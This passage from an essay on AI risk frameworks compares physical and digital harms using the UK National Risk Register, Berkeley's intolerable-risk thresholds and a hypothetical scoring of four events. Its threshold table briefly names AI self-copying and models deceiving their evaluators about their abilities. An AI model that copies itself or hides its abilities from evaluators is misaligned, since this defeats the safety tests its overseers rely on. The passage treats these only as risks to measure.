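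Data can also take much longer to recover than the services that use them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in the 2026 register in which attackers break into data centres. Disaster recovery could take days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. Trust might take even longer to recover, but it is very hard to measure, so any claim that it is permanently lost needs strong evidence.

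### Reasons that don't depend on gravity

Someone could accept all three premises and still want to keep the line because it is convenient. Injuries are usually easier to verify than non-physical harm, and a rule people can apply consistently may work better than a fairer one they can't. This argument is serious when applied to persuasion but weaker when applied to hacking. Even a death can be hard to trace to its cause, as the research on ransomware in hospitals shows.

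A framework can also include harms whose size is uncertain. The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that each score in the National Risk Register gets a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind the score. A company could similarly record, with low confidence, that a model might do great harm through persuasion.

The line is also convenient because it keeps the scope narrow. Safety teams have limited time, and a team that must assess every social effect of a model may do a worse job of assessing the risk from biological weapons. But Raman and colleagues argue that concentrating on the misuse of advanced abilities leaves out the harm that current models do, such as large-scale discrimination.

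The concern about attention is a reasonable argument for keeping the list of risks short, but a short list can include purely digital risks. Most company frameworks already cover only weapons, hacking and a few other risks.

The most troubling objection is that wide definitions of harm threaten lawful speech and trade. Raman and colleagues' definition of intolerable risk includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Women's suffrage altered norms in a way many people found unwelcome, and a regulator using this definition in 1910 might have tried to prevent it. Raman and colleagues also propose a threshold for systems that could displace many jobs and leave large groups in poverty. The poverty would be a real harm, but established firms could use the threshold to block a cheaper competitor.

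A law can reduce this danger by naming the conduct it covers, such as fraud, impersonation or breaking into a computer. It would protect a campaigner who uses AI to argue for lower taxes, while still covering one who uses it to send voters a false polling date. Testing how persuasive a model is doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Safeguards could bring the danger back, however, because a company might make its model refuse to discuss politics at all. There is therefore a good case for testing and monitoring political persuasion, but a weak one for letting officials decide which changes of opinion count as harm.

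### Choosing safeguards and ranking severity

The physical-digital line is more useful for choosing safeguards than for ranking severity. Robots need engineering that other AI systems don't, such as limits on force and speed, sensors that detect people, and a way to stop safely, since a flying drone that loses power can fall on someone. An agent that moves money needs different protections, such as spending limits, restricted permissions and a delay before large payments become final.

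A purely digital system can be more dangerous than a robot that needs physical safeguards. Suppose a hospital uses a robot to carry linen and a software agent to update prescriptions. The robot might bump into someone, so it needs sensors and soft edges. The agent needs neither, but an error in its dosing rule could poison hundreds of patients before anyone noticed. A framework that used the need for physical safeguards to measure severity would wrongly rank the robot as more dangerous.

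### Parallel scales in the UK's National Risk Register

The UK's National Risk Register compares different kinds of harm without first sorting them into physical and digital. The government scores the worst plausible version of each risk from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It publishes example scales for three measures, including deaths and economic cost. The bottom row of this table adds the value per death that these two scales imply, using the lowest figure from each scale in every band.

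| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1–8 | 9–40 | 41–200 | 201–1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| Economic cost | Millions of pounds | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions | Billions | Tens of billions |
| Implied value per death | £1 million | £1.1 million | £2.4 million | £5 million | £10 million |

The implied value of a life rises because the bands for deaths grow about fivefold at each step while the bands for cost grow tenfold. Economic losses therefore count for less, relative to deaths, in bigger events. Even so, the top figure of £10 million is close to the $13.7 million that the US Department of Transportation uses, and far below the $100 million implied by a minimum reading of OpenAI's threshold.

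The third published scale is for casualties, with figures about twice those for deaths. The register also covers losses other than deaths and money. A payments failure can score under essential services, and public outrage under behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 edition gives the attack on data centres the same "moderate" impact as an attack on a water company that could make people ill or kill them. It also adds a scenario for interference in democratic processes, although none of the seven dimensions is specifically about democracy.

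Parallel scales still need a rule for combining their scores. Suppose a payments failure scores 5 for the economy, 5 for essential services and 0 for everything else. The average of the seven scores is 1.4, while the highest is 5. In 2025 the UK government said that it combines the scores into one, and its 2026 guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences". For AI risks, a rule that gives a result close to the highest score seems better, because an average would understate any harm that is severe on only one or two scales.

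### Berkeley's intolerable-risk thresholds

Raman and colleagues take a different approach and propose separate thresholds for eight categories of risk. The table gives shortened versions.

| Category | A model crosses the threshold if, for example, it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Is substantially more useful to an attacker than existing sources |
| Cyberattacks | Can help create new or highly sophisticated attacks |
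| Autonomy | Can copy itself or substantially speed up AI research |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Beats existing methods of fraud, or spreads misinformation that does immediate severe harm |
| Deception | Can persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
| Toxicity | Produces illegal toxic content on request |
| Discrimination | Exceeds accepted limits for bias and produces very unequal outcomes |
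| Socioeconomic disruption | Can displace many jobs and leave large groups in poverty |

Most of these thresholds don't require physical harm, so the list avoids the main fault of the efficacy matrix. It also treats deceiving evaluators as a danger in itself, which makes sense because a model that hides its abilities can defeat the tests for every other category.

But some thresholds on the list are harder to test before release than others. A developer can check whether a model helps with hacking, whereas unequal outcomes depend on who uses the model and for what. The persuasion threshold covers fraud and immediate harm, so a year-long campaign of subtle political messages could fall outside it. Raman and colleagues don't want every threshold to stop development. For misinformation, they suggest a developer might instead restrict some uses or add protections. They also want thresholds to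 account for small harms that compound, but give no formula for this.

### Scoring four events

Another replacement is to score each event on several factors and rank events by the total. The hypothetical scheme here uses five factors, each scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning greater concern. Scores of 2 and 4 are for cases in between.

| Factor | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Up to 8 deaths, or millions of pounds | 41–200 deaths, or hundreds of millions | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions |
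| Irreversibility | Recovery within a day | Recovery within months | No recovery |
| Speed | A year or more | Days | Minutes or less |
| Reach | One site | One region or industry | Several countries |
| Difficulty of detection | Event and cause soon clear | Event clear, cause uncertain | Both may stay unknown |

The four events are NotPetya, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a hypothetical year-long persuasion campaign that changes the result of a national election, and a hypothetical accident in which a robot permanently cripples a worker's hand.

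| Factor | NotPetya | 2010 crash | Persuasion campaign | Robot injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Irreversibility | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Speed | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Reach | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Difficulty of detection | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Some of these scores are better supported than others. NotPetya's $10 billion of damage falls in the register's band for billions of pounds. The crash gets 2 for severity because most of the fall in prices reversed, but the real loss is a guess. The campaign's 4 for severity is a judgement about how bad it is when an election isn't fair, since the scales for deaths and money don't measure that kind of harm.

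With equal weights, the campaign ranks first and the robot injury last. In the next table, one factor has 60% of the weight and the others have 10% each.

| Factor with 60% of the weight | NotPetya | 2010 crash | Persuasion campaign | Robot injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Irreversibility | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Speed | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Reach | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
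| Difficulty of detection | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 1.8 |

If speed matters most, the crash ranks first and the persuasion campaign falls from first place to last. If reach matters most, NotPetya ranks first. If irreversibility gets more than 60% of the weight and the other factors share the rest equally, one crippled hand ranks above every other case, including a stolen national election.

The ranking also depends on whether the campaign changed the election outcome, which investigators would probably find hard to establish. If it only changed opinions for a few months, it might score 1 for severity and 3 for irreversibility. Its equal-weight average would then drop to 2.8, below the crash's.

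More seriously, adding scores lets a high score on one factor make up for a low score on another. Each step on the severity scale is a tenfold change in cost, so with equal weights, one extra point for speed cancels out a tenfold fall in cost, which is hard to defend.

It seems better to filter by severity first and then use the other factors to choose the response. With a minimum severity of 3, NotPetya and the persuasion campaign would pass, while the robot injury would remain a matter for workplace safety rules. The response to something as fast as NotPetya should be largely automatic, for example using systems that isolate infected computers. The response to a campaign that is hard to detect should include testing the model before release and regularly checking how people use it.

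The filter should apply to the worst plausible version of an event, as it does in the UK register, not only to what happened. The 2010 crash did little lasting damage, but a similar one that set off forced sales and bank failures could score 5 for severity. A fault in one robot might kill a few people, but the same fault in a million self-driving cars could kill many more.

### What scoring would cost

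The UK's risk assessment draws on hundreds of experts, and few AI companies could do the same for every new model. A company that scores its own products also has a reason to score them leniently. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. Outside scorers would have less reason to be lenient, but they would need access to the models and the company's test results.

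Numbers can hide disagreements about values. Raman and colleagues point out that people may accept different risks if they measure harm by quality of life instead of by lives lost. They also note that infrastructure damage a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poorer one. A global cost in dollars would treat the damage as equal in both countries. Publishing the weights would at least let people object to them, though it would also show companies which factor is cheapest to improve.

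Scoring can also draw attention towards whatever is easiest to estimate. Raman and colleagues warn that probabilistic risk assessment, used alone, may favour dangers whose probability experts can meaningfully estimate. Engineers know a lot about how often robot arms fail but very little about how often a model might change an election. A scheme that gave low scores where evidence is missing would undercount non-physical harm, as the physical-digital line can.

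Finally, scoring is too slow for incident triggers, because a developer with 72 hours to report an intrusion can't work out in that time how much it will eventually cost.
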